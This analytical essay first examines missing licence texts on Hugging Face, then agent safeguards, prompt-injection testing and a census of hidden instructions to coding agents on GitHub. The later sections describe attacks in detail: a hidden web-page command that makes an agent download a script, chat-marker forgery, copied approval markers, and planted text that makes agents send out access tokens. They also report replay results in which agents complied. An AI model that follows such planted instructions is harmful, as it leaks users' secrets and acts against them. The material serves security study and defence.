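The gap between 74.2 per cent for applications and 3.2 per cent for models partly results from how the audit selected them. A model counted as permissive if its Hugging Face metadata named one of the three licences, whereas an application counted only if ScanCode found such a licence in its files. An application with no licence file was therefore unlikely to be included, which helps explain why 91.9 per cent of the applications had the text.

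The full set of chains allows a fairer comparison because it includes items regardless of licence. In that set, applications were still about nine times as likely as models to have a licence file (60.2 per cent against 6.6 per cent), and 3.5 per cent of datasets had one.

The design of the two sites probably explains much of it. According to GitHub's *Licensing a repository*, the site identifies a project's licence by comparing its LICENSE file with known licence texts, and it offers a choice of licences to anyone creating a project. On Hugging Face, according to its *Hub documentation*, the licence shown on a model's page comes from metadata at the top of the README, which the uploader can fill in through a form. Jewitt and colleagues say that Hugging Face's policy calls for a separate licence file but that the site doesn't enforce this. An uploader can therefore add the label without opening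 the licence.

Licence texts are most often missing from the datasets and models at the start of the chain, while the applications at the end include them much more often. For example, the popular Apache-labelled model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 lacks the full text, and 907 applications in the audit depend on it. Practice therefore does not consistently get worse as models move downstream, although derivative models do tend to have shorter cards and looser licences than their parents.

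Jewitt and colleagues argue that those 907 applications can't pass on a licence text that was never included. This is overstated for an Apache licence, since anyone can copy the standard text from the Apache Software Foundation's website, and nobody has to keep a notice that doesn't exist. The MIT text is harder to supply because it includes the copyright owner's name and a year, which a downstream developer would have to guess. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a widely used dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, has an MIT label without the full text.

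### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Large organisations did no better. Jewitt and colleagues looked at the 15 verified organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face among those in their sample. Only 7 of these organisations' 462 permissively labelled datasets and models had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Three came from Intel, three from the research institute Ai2 and one from Microsoft. None of the 116 from Google, the 133 from Meta or the five from OpenAI passed, and none of those 254 contained the full text at all. About 11 per cent of Google's and 4.5 per cent of Meta's had a copyright notice. (BERT is not in Google's count because it sits under a separate account. Some of the other organisations had only one or two items, so their scores mean little.)

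Jewitt and colleagues conclude that if companies with legal departments can't comply, it is unrealistic to expect individuals to. But adding a text file takes a minute. More likely, the companies see no need, since leaving the text out of their own releases puts them at little legal risk. Any difficulty falls on the people who redistribute the work. Meta requires anyone who distributes a Llama model to supply a copy of the Llama licence, yet its permissively licensed releases in this sample came without their licence texts.

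### What happens to the notices that exist

For the few datasets and models that had both the licence text and a notice, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether the models and applications that used them kept the notice. They converted each notice to lowercase, removed its punctuation and searched for the same string downstream, so a reworded credit would count as lost.

Of 58 links from such a dataset to a model, 16 (27.59 per cent) preserved the notice, compared with 121 (5.75 per cent) of 2,104 links from such a model to an application. The dataset figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 58 links. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 40 per cent, and that range should be wider because the links come from at most 23 datasets.

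For 27 applications, both the dataset and the model had notices, and 12 of those applications kept both. That share is surprisingly high, given how few applications keep even one. This may be because a handful of developers published the whole chain themselves, though the audit doesn't cover this.

Both figures show that developers seldom pass on credit, even when the owner has written the notice for them to copy. The application figure can't be read as a rate of violations, because an application that only names a model passes on no copy of it. The dataset figure can't be read that way either, because courts have not settled whether a trained model contains a copy of its training data. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, a position paper on these uncertainties, notes that there is no widely accepted standard for licensing models.

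### Whether a missing text matters

One objection to the audit is that the missing licence file is just a clerical oversight. An owner who picks "mit" from a menu evidently means the MIT licence, and anyone can look up what it allows.

Hugging Face's contract with its users supports this. Under its *Terms of Service* (2022), content that carries notice of a customary licence, such as an open-source one, is meant to stay under that licence. Anyone who makes a repository public also grants every user a permanent right to use, copy, distribute and change the content "through our Services and functionalities". This grant was still in the May 2026 version, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service. It is unclear whether the grant covers a company that downloads a model and runs it in its own product, but it does mean that a public upload without a valid licence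 is not closed to everybody.

Jewitt and colleagues reply that the permission and its conditions are in the licence text, not in the label. Without the text and notices, they argue, a developer can't show that a particular use is allowed, and the use may fall outside the licence. Ordinary copyright would then apply, and only the owner could copy or change the work. They cite courts that have enforced open-source conditions, including an American appeals court in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) and a Paris court that awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange in 2024. They add that they are not lawyers and are describing exposure to risk.

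Those cases involved users who broke a licence's conditions, so they don't show that an owner could label a model "MIT" and then sue someone who relied on the label.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided a closer case, *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group, LLC*, in 2015. Art Drauglis had posted a photograph on Flickr under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 2.0. A map publisher used it on the cover of an atlas, with a credit on the back that named the photographers and the licence. Drauglis sued, partly because the atlas had neither the licence text nor a link to it. The judge ruled for the publisher. The licence lets people supply either a copy of its text or a "Uniform Resource Identifier", and she held that its name was enough to identify it.

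The judge held Drauglis to the licence he had chosen on a website, which suggests that a label can matter a lot, though nobody in the case disputed that the licence existed. But the name was enough only because that licence allows an identifier in place of the text. MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 don't allow this, so someone who redistributes a model with only the label is in a weaker position than the map publisher was.

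The objection is therefore mostly right about people who download a labelled model and run it, since the owner has told them they may. It is weaker for people who upload a derivative, because they must then supply the licence text themselves.

Software distributors faced the same problem long before model hubs existed. In 2009 somebody asked the Fedora Linux mailing list about a package whose metadata listed its licence as "MIT" but which had no licence file. Callaway (2009), in *Does every file in the upstream tarball need to have a license?*, advised asking the authors to add the missing licence statements, or at least to say which licence covered the unmarked files. Treating the gap as a defect worth fixing seems about right.

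Sometimes the licence text also contains conditions that the label does not suggest. The "modified MIT" licence of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, requires companies to display the model's name prominently in any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month (Willison, 2026).

### Labels that are wrong

The clerical objection also holds only if the person who chose the label had the right to choose it and chose correctly. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit by lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and original licence terms. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent of licences were missing and the error rate was above 50 per cent. Some labels allowed more than the datasets' creators intended.

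These errors could affect what kinds of model people can lawfully build. The same audit found that datasets closed to commercial use dominate some important categories, including less widely spoken languages, creative tasks and newer synthetic data. A wrong label on one of these datasets could lead a company to use data it has no right to use.

Adding licence texts would not stop people from mislabelling others' datasets, since they could paste in the whole MIT licence just as easily. A copyright notice would help a little more, because it gives a cautious developer a name to check.

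### Ordinary software packages

Missing licences are common in ordinary software too, but Jewitt and colleagues' comparison is not like for like. They compare their rates of over 90 per cent with 14.91 per cent for Maven, 7.3 per cent for npm and 13.43 per cent for PyPI, the main package registries for Java, JavaScript and Python. The figures come from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Open Source License Usage*, in which Wu, Bao and colleagues examined the metadata of packages published up to the end of 2022 but did not look for licence texts. They call a licence "incomplete" when its name lacks a version, as in "BSD", and their figure for npm is 0.47 per cent, not 7.3.

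Their count of packages with no identifiable licence in the metadata is more useful:

| Registry | Language | No identifiable licence | Name without a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Java | 56.4% | 14.9% |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 34.6% | 1.1% |
| PyPI | Python | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| npm | JavaScript | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Cargo | Rust | 2.7% | under 0.1% |

RedMonk put the equivalent measure on Hugging Face, the share of models with no licence tag, at almost 70 per cent. That is higher than in any of the five registries, though not far from Maven, which doesn't require a licence in the file that the researchers read. Other counts differ, such as the Open Source Initiative's *The most popular licenses for each language in 2023*, which reports no licence for 8 per cent of JavaScript packages and 27 per cent of .NET packages.

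The best comparison for licence files is a study by Riehle and colleagues, which Jewitt and colleagues also cite. It found that 34 per cent of GitHub repositories had no licence file, close to the 39.8 per cent of applications without one in the audit's full set of chains. AI applications therefore look much like other software in this respect, while the models and datasets stand out.

A registry can use both labels and files. Python's *PEP 639*, a packaging standard, supports a short licence expression in a package's metadata and licence files inside the package. Hugging Face could do something similar by asking for the owner's name when an uploader picks a licence, then writing the file automatically.

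## Safeguards and prompt-injection tests in 157 agent projects

AI agents need protection against prompt injection. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for safeguards and tests in 157 open-source agent projects. At least 143 had an approval or authorisation control, but only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

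### What counted as a safeguard

The researchers searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent", "coding agent" and "browser agent", then added projects from curated lists and related repositories. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026 and let a language model take actions such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser. Nearly half of the 157 projects write or maintain software, and about a fifth are personal assistants.

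Reviewers went through each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. Automated searches and a language model's summaries helped them find relevant passages, which they checked by hand. They recorded the ways the agent can act, the safeguards on its actions, the tests, and the risk scenarios. A risk scenario is a chain of steps by which untrusted text or the agent's own behaviour could reach something sensitive.

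Reviewers had to base every label on something in the repository. They labelled capabilities and safeguards separately, so a shell (a tool for running commands on the computer) got one label and the approval prompt for its commands got another. A safeguard counted if reviewers could see it, whether or not it worked, so a sandbox that users have to switch on would presumably count the same as one that always runs. The study did not test whether a command could escape from a project's sandbox.

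The counts can also be too low, since a project may get protection from a hosted service or a deployment setting that its public files don't mention. The researchers settled doubtful cases by discussion, but because the categories changed during the study, they did not measure how often two reviewers would independently choose the same label. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, though these problems are unlikely to account for the large ones.

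### Approval, sandboxing and permission rules

The model can run commands in 148 of the 157 projects. These are the safeguards that reviewers found in those 148:

| Safeguard | What it does | Projects | Share of the 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and authorisation | Requires an explicit grant before a powerful action | 137 | 92.6% |
| Sandboxing and isolation | Runs the action in a closed-off workspace or container | 103 | 69.6% |
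| Permission policy | Sets rules for which commands, files and tools the agent may use | 98 | 66.2% |
| Secret management | Limits where keys can be stored, logged or passed on | 94 | 63.5% |

Approval depends on a person paying attention. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They note that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much permission. Four of the five agents relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. Some of these four also appeared to have a second model review actions automatically, which saves users effort but gives them little idea why the model allowed an action. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in the fifth agent, ChatGPT's agent mode.

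A permission policy blocks a forbidden command every time, but somebody has to think of the command in advance. A sandbox limits the damage that any command can do, even one nobody foresaw. It still has to allow some access, since an agent that fixes code must be able to change the code.

The approval category, at 92.6 per cent of projects, covers more than asking a person before running a command. Dai and colleagues give the example of Cherry Studio, a desktop application that requires an access token from any program calling its local interface. The token shows that the caller has permission to connect, not that a person has looked at a particular action.

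The percentages also barely change between routes, with approval controls appearing in 92 to 94 per cent of projects for commands, browsers, plugins and outside services alike. That would be expected if a project got credit for having an approval control anywhere, even on a different route. The figure for commands is therefore better read as the share of command-running projects that have an approval or authorisation control somewhere in the project.

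Even so, by these numbers, between 34 and 45 of the 148 projects have such a control but no sandbox. If a user of one of these projects approves a harmful command, nothing visible in the public code would contain the damage.

### From a web page to a command

Suppose the student gives *mailhand* a browser for opening links in emails and a shell for converting attachments. A stranger sends an email about an unpaid invoice, with a link to a web page. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to fix a display problem by running a certain command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

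Several safeguards could interrupt the attack:

1. *mailhand* tries to open the page. A rule that allows only listed websites would stop it here. Of the 119 projects with browser access, 73 per cent have some control over domains or browser sessions. But a short list of allowed sites would also block most of the links in an ordinary inbox.
2. The page's text reaches the model. If *mailhand* labels the text as untrusted, as Anthropic advises, the model may ignore the instruction. It may also follow it.
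3. The model asks to run the command. A permission policy that allows only the file-conversion program would refuse, however convincing the page was.
4. If the policy doesn't cover the command, an approval prompt can show it to the user, who may notice that converting an invoice shouldn't require a script from an unknown server.
5. If the user approves, the command runs in a sandbox. Without network access, the download fails. With network access but no access to the user's files, the script runs but finds little to steal.

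Now suppose the student connects an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and one of its tools runs scripts. The student's permission policy and approval prompt apply only to the original shell, and the server runs outside the sandbox. If the same web page contains instructions to use the new tool, steps 3 to 5 won't stop the model from following them. An overnight mode that approves every request automatically would cause a similar problem, because nobody would review the requests.

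Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes of this kind in 152 of the 157 projects. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a shell, file tools, a browser, web tools and MCP servers. In 123 projects, they found an action that the project checks in one mode but the agent might reach through another. These cases need review but are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the projects may protect every route. A few records are more worrying, such as the one for hexstrike-ai, where reviewers found no sandbox and an interface without authentication that could reach the host computer's shell.

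Checks on a single route can also conflict. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that surrounds an agent's model, lists several examples. A script that runs before each action may allow something that a deny rule forbids, or an old "always allow" may override a newer refusal. A settings file inside a project can also widen the agent's permissions, which is dangerous if the project came from a stranger. The paper proposes applying all refusals first, so that nothing later can reverse them, but reports that its own software does not yet do this.

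Dai and colleagues recommend attaching controls to whatever needs protecting instead of to each interface. In *mailhand*, every route to a command would then go through the same check, including routes that the student adds later. They also recommend that each powerful route have a test that fails if someone removes the safeguard. The advice is sensible, and a developer could follow much of it without solving prompt injection.

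### Who tests for prompt injection

Tests are much less common for attacks than for ordinary bugs:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or attack exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

A security test checks that a program enforces a restriction. For example, Browser Use, a popular browser agent, tests that it blocks prohibited websites even when someone adds login text to the address to get around the block. A prompt-injection test checks how an agent responds to hostile text meant to make it do something the user didn't ask for.

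A good test of an agent's limits can make an injection test less necessary. If a test shows that *mailhand* blocks every command except file conversion, it matters little whether an attack or a mistake caused the model to issue another command. The other 149 projects may therefore have tests that are relevant to injection. But tests of an agent's limits can't catch an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as telling an email agent to forward bank statements.

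Some of the eight projects may not test a model's behaviour either. One of them, oh-my-claudecode, checks that the parts of its prompts stay in the right order and that it rejects file paths containing line breaks. These checks block some ways of injecting instructions, but they don't test what the model does after reading a malicious page.

The paper also says that 97.8 per cent of affected projects lack injection tests. This appears to mean 44 of the 45 projects in which reviewers recorded a path from untrusted text to an action. Of those 45 projects, 39 have approval or authorisation controls and 27 have a permission policy, yet apparently only one has an injection test. The true number of exposed projects is probably well above 45, since 119 of the 157 have browser access and nearly any web page could contain hostile text. (Hidden text for AI agents does occur on GitHub, although *Who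 Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that its main use is by projects directing their own agents.)

Projects that have tests can still leave much of their code untested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests of ten agents with at least 10,000 stars each. They focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that interprets tool-use requests. On average, the tests ran 44 per cent of the lines in this code. The tests also detected 34 per cent of the small faults that the researchers inserted.

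Results varied widely around the averages. The tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent, caught 71 per cent of the inserted faults, while those of RD-Agent, a research agent, caught under 4 per cent. Browser Use has 869 tests, but they caught only 25 per cent. The code that decides whether to allow an action was generally better tested than the code that coordinates the agent's work. This is reassuring about the individual checks, but less so about other routes by which an action can bypass them.

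### Login controls and a four-hour audit

Earlier studies of popular AI projects found weaker security in other areas. In 2025, *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk*, by Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues, examined 89 open-source applications built around a language model, each with more than 1,000 stars. It mainly covered how the applications are built and who can access them and their data, and did not look for defences against prompt injection.

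Fewer than a quarter of the applications had access controls, although 37 supported several users and 54 let people upload personal files. (The paper's stated exclusions would leave 138 applications, not 89.) Many of the applications run on one person's computer, where a login may be unnecessary, but problems arise when somebody puts one on a shared server. ChuanhuChatGPT, for instance, stores chat histories as local files, so one user might be able to find and read another's conversations.

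This low rate of access control is compatible with the high rate of approval in the 157 projects, because a coding agent on a laptop may ask for approval before it runs a command and still have no login. Both protections matter when several people share an agent, since hostile text in one person's file could lead the agent to somebody else's data.

In late 2024 and early 2025, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, audited 25 widely used AI projects for flaws. The work was funded by Alpha-Omega, which supports open-source security. Only two of the projects were classed as agents, and many of the rest were libraries or tools for training models, so the results describe the software around agents more than agents themselves.

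Basic security practices were often missing:

- 19 projects did not use security static analysis, in which a program scans the code for known kinds of flaw.
- 16 had no security policy telling outsiders how to report a vulnerability.
- 20 depended on packages with known vulnerabilities, though in a few cases most of these were in example code.
- None consistently had two maintainers approve each change.

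The auditors then spent four hours reading each project's code, about 100 hours in total, and found ten flaws specific to AI. In the previous two years, 13 of the projects had disclosed vulnerabilities, but only one of those vulnerabilities was specific to AI. The 12 projects without disclosures showed no sign of earlier security work, so a lack of disclosures in this field may only mean that nobody has looked for vulnerabilities.

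One of the flaws was a small coding mistake that allowed prompt injection. The application joined several messages into one string, using markers to show where each message began and ended and whether it came from a user or the system. It did not remove those markers from users' messages. An attacker could therefore type the marker that ends a user's message, then the one that begins a system message, and then instructions that the model would treat as the developer's own. A developer can fix this by filtering or encoding the markers in users' messages, and can test the fix with a single hostile message.

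Another flaw had no obvious fix. One application answered questions about documents that users uploaded. The auditors showed that a hostile document could make it give harmful health advice or ignore the other documents. They couldn't point to a faulty line of code, because reading untrusted documents was the application's purpose. A test can measure how often such attacks succeed, but passing it would not prove the application is safe.

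AgentGPT, one of the two agents in the audit, is also among the 157 projects. Dai and colleagues found that it puts text from outside sources into its prompts for writing summaries, and they found no adversarial test for this.

### Security rules in instruction files

Telling an agent what not to do takes less work than building a sandbox. Many projects have an instruction file for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Anthropic's Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for OpenAI's Codex. Agents load this file at the start of each session. It usually explains how the project works and may include rules such as "never push to the main branch".

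Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories and read a random sample of 332. Security came up in 14.8 per cent of the sample, or about 49 files, compared with 75.9 per cent for testing. Given the sample size, the true share for security could plausibly be between 11 and 19 per cent.

That figure doesn't measure how many files restrict the agent. One of the paper's examples of security content describes how the project's software separates its users' workspaces, which helps the agent write code but doesn't limit the agent's actions. A rule about when to push code would limit them, but it might well have been counted under "development process", a category that covers 65 per cent of the files.

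*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), a later study, used a different definition and found security rules more often. Its definition covered any rule whose violation could expose data, interrupt a system or bypass a required approval. A language model classified 201 of 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files (42 per cent) as having at least one such rule.

Written rules seem to affect what agents do. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues followed two projects that introduced a rule about indenting code by four spaces. The share of the agent's lines that broke the rule fell from 61 to 11 per cent in one project and from 20 to 8 per cent in the other. These falls are large, but two projects can't establish that the rule caused them. An 11 per cent failure rate, a nuisance for indentation, would be disastrous for a rule against deleting customer records.

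Explicit permissions are much rarer than written rules. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found them in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5 per cent), compared with 33 per cent of the files that control GitHub's automated workflows. The paper calls the agent figure only indicative. The agent files include Cursor rules and Copilot instructions, which are mostly prose, but developers often set permissions in a separate configuration file (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026). Some developers also keep those settings outside the project's repository.

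### Written rules and built-in controls

Yan asked whether Claude Code could enforce the rules that developers write. Claude Code has deny rules, which block an action, and ask rules, which require approval. It also has sandbox settings and other controls that developers can use without writing code. In August 2026, Yan compared these controls with the rules in the 481 files. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and who had to approve it.

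| Written rule | Matching control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A deny rule can block that command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | An ask rule can require approval for the Git command |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | No | No built-in control reads what is in a commit |
| Delete the team only after all its members have shut down | No | The control can't see whether they have shut down |

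A program picked out 4,661 passages with words such as "must", "never" or "only". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144, or 16.6 per cent. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. They agreed closely on which rules had a match. Their labels, after they resolved their disagreements, lowered the estimated share of rules with a matching control to 4.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.7.

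The model overrated controls that cover only part of a rule. For example, one file has an instruction to run `npm publish`, which releases a software package, only when cutting a release. An ask rule can require approval each time the agent tries to publish, but it can't check whether a release is due. Under Yan's strict standard, this is not a match. Many developers would probably welcome the extra prompt, so 4.4 per cent understates how often a built-in control would be useful.

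A missing match also does not mean that a project has no protection. A team can use a secret scanner or write its own check, and Yan did not count either as a built-in control. Some of the rules cover the code that the agent writes, such as a ban on a risky function, and a code scanner is the natural tool for enforcing them. The study also did not check whether developers had switched on the controls that do exist. Most projects in the sample are recent and obscure, and 58 per cent have no stars. The word search found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files.

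A developer can't tell from a rule's wording whether Claude Code could enforce it. A deny rule could enforce some rules that begin with "never", but others depend entirely on the model's judgement, and the developer gets no warning when writing either kind. Yan suggests that the software could show beside each rule whether a control enforces it, so developers would at least know where they need something stronger.

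In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026), Dhuri tested what agents do with a written rules file. The paper compares the file with a filter Dhuri built to block forbidden requests to a mock online service. It doesn't compare the file with the agents' built-in permission controls, because Dhuri switched off their approval prompts.

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each worked on small projects that gave them a chance to do something they shouldn't. In one kind of project, the official route rejected a request and the documentation mentioned a forbidden alternative. In another, planted text contained an instruction to send the agent's access token to a certain address. The agents had no instruction file, a file with security rules, or a neutral file of about the same length.

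With the gate in place, agents tried to make a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service seven times, although the service refused them in three of those runs. In two runs, one with Codex and one with OpenCode, the agent followed the planted text and sent its token.

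These results don't show whether the rules file made the agents safer, because a mistake in the script meant that the agents never faced the mock service with the rules file but without the gate. The file may have helped, but five runs are far too few to be sure. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried to do so in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt.

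One rule in the file also made Codex do worse on Dhuri's hidden tests. It required a special key on requests that someone might repeat, such as payments, so that the program wouldn't process them twice. Codex applied the rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score fell from 99 to 68 per cent. The other agents' scores, including those of Google's Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's interpretation was defensible, since the file also said to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, but a safeguard is hard to rely on when agents interpret it differently.

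The gate returned the same decision for every agent, but only because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance. Developers can also list commands such as `npm publish`, but they have no such list for keeping customers' secrets out of log files, because someone or something must first recognise what counts as a secret.

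## Hidden instructions to AI agents on GitHub

Only eight of the 157 agent projects had tests for prompt injection. How much that matters depends partly on how often people attempt it. GitHub is a good place to find out because many projects there run agents that read text written by strangers. An agent may sort new issues (bug reports and requests, which anyone with an account can post), review pull requests (proposed code changes) or fix bugs by itself. Some can also run commands or change the repository.

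For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, along with the README files of two million popular repositories, for text that people can't see but agents can read. This text is usually hidden in an HTML comment, a passage enclosed in special markers. GitHub never displays the passage, but most agents receive it with the rest of the raw text. A maintainer may therefore see an ordinary bug report while the project's agent also gets a paragraph of instructions.

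They found 2,281 posts with hidden text meant for AI agents, and only 43 of these were attacks.

### Why a keyword search fails

The simplest way to find prompt injections is to search for typical wording, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 such phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 (43 per cent) were real injections.

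Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list of phrases on one month of GitHub posts. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false. Among the false matches, 53 were ordinary English, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects or filters attacks. A precision of 6 per cent is too low for counting attacks, and a list of phrases also misses attacks that are worded differently or written in other languages. They therefore searched for concealment instead of wording, although this misses any attack that is not concealed.

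### From 142.7 million posts to 2,281

Two thirds of the posts came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026. Nakibly and Babo used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, for comments and for earlier months, which the crawl didn't cover.

GH Archive has large gaps. In August 2026 it held only about 2 per cent as many issues as the crawl recorded, and it has no text for pull requests after 9 October 2025. Where the two sources overlap, hidden text for agents is about equally common in both, so researchers can still use the archive to estimate rates, but not totals. The crawl found eight attacks in August, and a researcher who used only the archive would probably have found none.

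Nakibly and Babo narrowed the posts down in five steps:

1. A program extracted the HTML comments and discarded markers that well-known apps and bots leave behind. This left 4.9 million posts with hidden text, or 3.4 per cent.
2. A small, fast language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged any post whose hidden text might be aimed at an AI agent. Its instructions were to flag when unsure, and it flagged 34,448.
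3. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, examined those again and kept 13,141.
4. A second program removed 7,890 posts whose hidden text came entirely from a template.
5. Reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

Many projects supply a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the whole template into each new post, so the person posting appears to have hidden the guidance. To catch this, the researchers compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025. This step removed 60 per cent of what the two models had kept. Without it, the study could have counted a single template line for agents as hundreds of hidden instructions from hundreds of people.

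The reviewers looked at each full post, the repository and, where relevant, its code. They dropped false positives, owners' tests of their own agents and harmless security tests. They also dropped 1,028 markers because only ordinary software read them or the reviewers could not find anything that did.

Attacks were the hardest kind to identify automatically. Of the posts that reached the reviewers, Terra had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It had given another 11 attacks a milder label. Relying on Terra alone would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold.

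The census's recall is unknown because nobody read a sample of the posts that the models rejected. The census would also miss any attack that misled the screening model. To guard against this, the researchers marked the hidden text as data and told the model never to follow it, but Luna followed some of the attacks in a later experiment.

### Four uses of hidden text

| Kind | Posts | Share | Typical case |
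|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration | 1,519 | 67% | A project's agents leave notes for each other |
| Content override | 374 | 16% | A team tells its AI reviewer which language to use |
| Defensive text | 345 | 15% | A project tells contributors' agents to leave part of a form to a person |
| Attack | 43 | 2% | An outsider tries to make a project's agent reveal an access token |

Nakibly and Babo count text as an attack only if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. A sentence that is a setting when a maintainer writes it can therefore be an attack when a stranger does.

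Most defensive text is meant to control the agents that people use to contribute to a project. In 56 per cent of the 313 cases in the crawl, the project tells agents not to edit the part of a pull request meant for humans. OpenHands, a project that makes coding agents, does this so that a person vouches for the testing. About 32 per cent of cases ask agents to identify themselves, and 4 per cent are traps, such as a request to add robot emojis to the title, which reveal that a machine wrote the post. Three projects account for 69 per cent of the cases. This text does not protect a project's own agent from an attacker.

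Content override is a looser category. About 40 per cent of it configures a team's AI reviewer, and 43 posts are requests for reviews in Japanese. Another 11 per cent is plans for the AI that the author deliberately hid from human reviewers. About 6 per cent is promotion. For instance, the screenpipe project asks every agent to put its promotional header on files it creates, even in other people's projects, which seems close to an attack on the agent's user. Counting all the promotional posts (about 22) as attacks would raise the number of attacks by half.

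Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to get the agent to do a side job, and eight tried to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request. Eleven of the side jobs came from one account, which posted the same bait in its own repositories to collect stars and followers from any agent that took up the work. In another case, a user of a Discord game bot requested a new command and hid in the request an instruction to secretly award them a million points.

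The rest were fairly well aimed. Nineteen of the 43 appeared in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's configuration first. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the attacks were still online and intact. Only one targeted project had removed the post, and closing an issue doesn't remove its text.

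Of the two million repositories, 107 had hidden text for agents in their README, and only four of those contained attacks. The four contained two distinct texts, each found in a project and a renamed copy of it. So few attacks are unsurprising, because maintainers write the README and would be attacking their own users.

### Notes that anyone can forge

In the largest category, projects steer their own agents through hidden comments. In one project, aidevops, an agent posts a hidden claim before working on an issue, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Project insiders wrote 94 per cent of the posts in this category. Between June and September 2026, the rate of the practice rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects using it rose from 11 to 69. Five projects account for more than half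 of the posts.

Suppose the student behind *mailhand*, the hypothetical email agent, runs two agents in its repository. One reviews pull requests and leaves a hidden marker when it approves. The other merges any pull request that has the marker. The marker is plain text in a public thread, so a stranger can copy it from an old pull request and paste it into a new one. The merging agent will then merge the stranger's code unless it also checks which account posted the marker.

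In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the software that reads these markers checks who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real marker. In the closest case, an attacker falsely told the triage agent of Microsoft's agent-framework project that an issue had already passed review, in a note whose format the attacker had invented. An attack with a copied marker is therefore plausible but so far unproven. Projects can avoid this risk by checking who wrote a marker or by recording approvals as labels, which only maintainers can set.

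### Replaying the attacks

The researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline to test whether they could work. They gave each post to five models, each with a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models could call tools to run commands, read files, add labels and post comments, but the tools were imitations that did nothing. Each model received each post twice, once in full and once without its HTML comments, and gave one response each time.

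| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna complied in 19 per cent of cases, including one in which it complied only partly. It followed none of the 11 near-identical bait issues, so its rate on the other 32 attacks was 25 per cent. Forged verdicts fooled it most often, in four of eight cases. The result is more worrying than one failure among five models might suggest, because small, fast models like Luna are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue.

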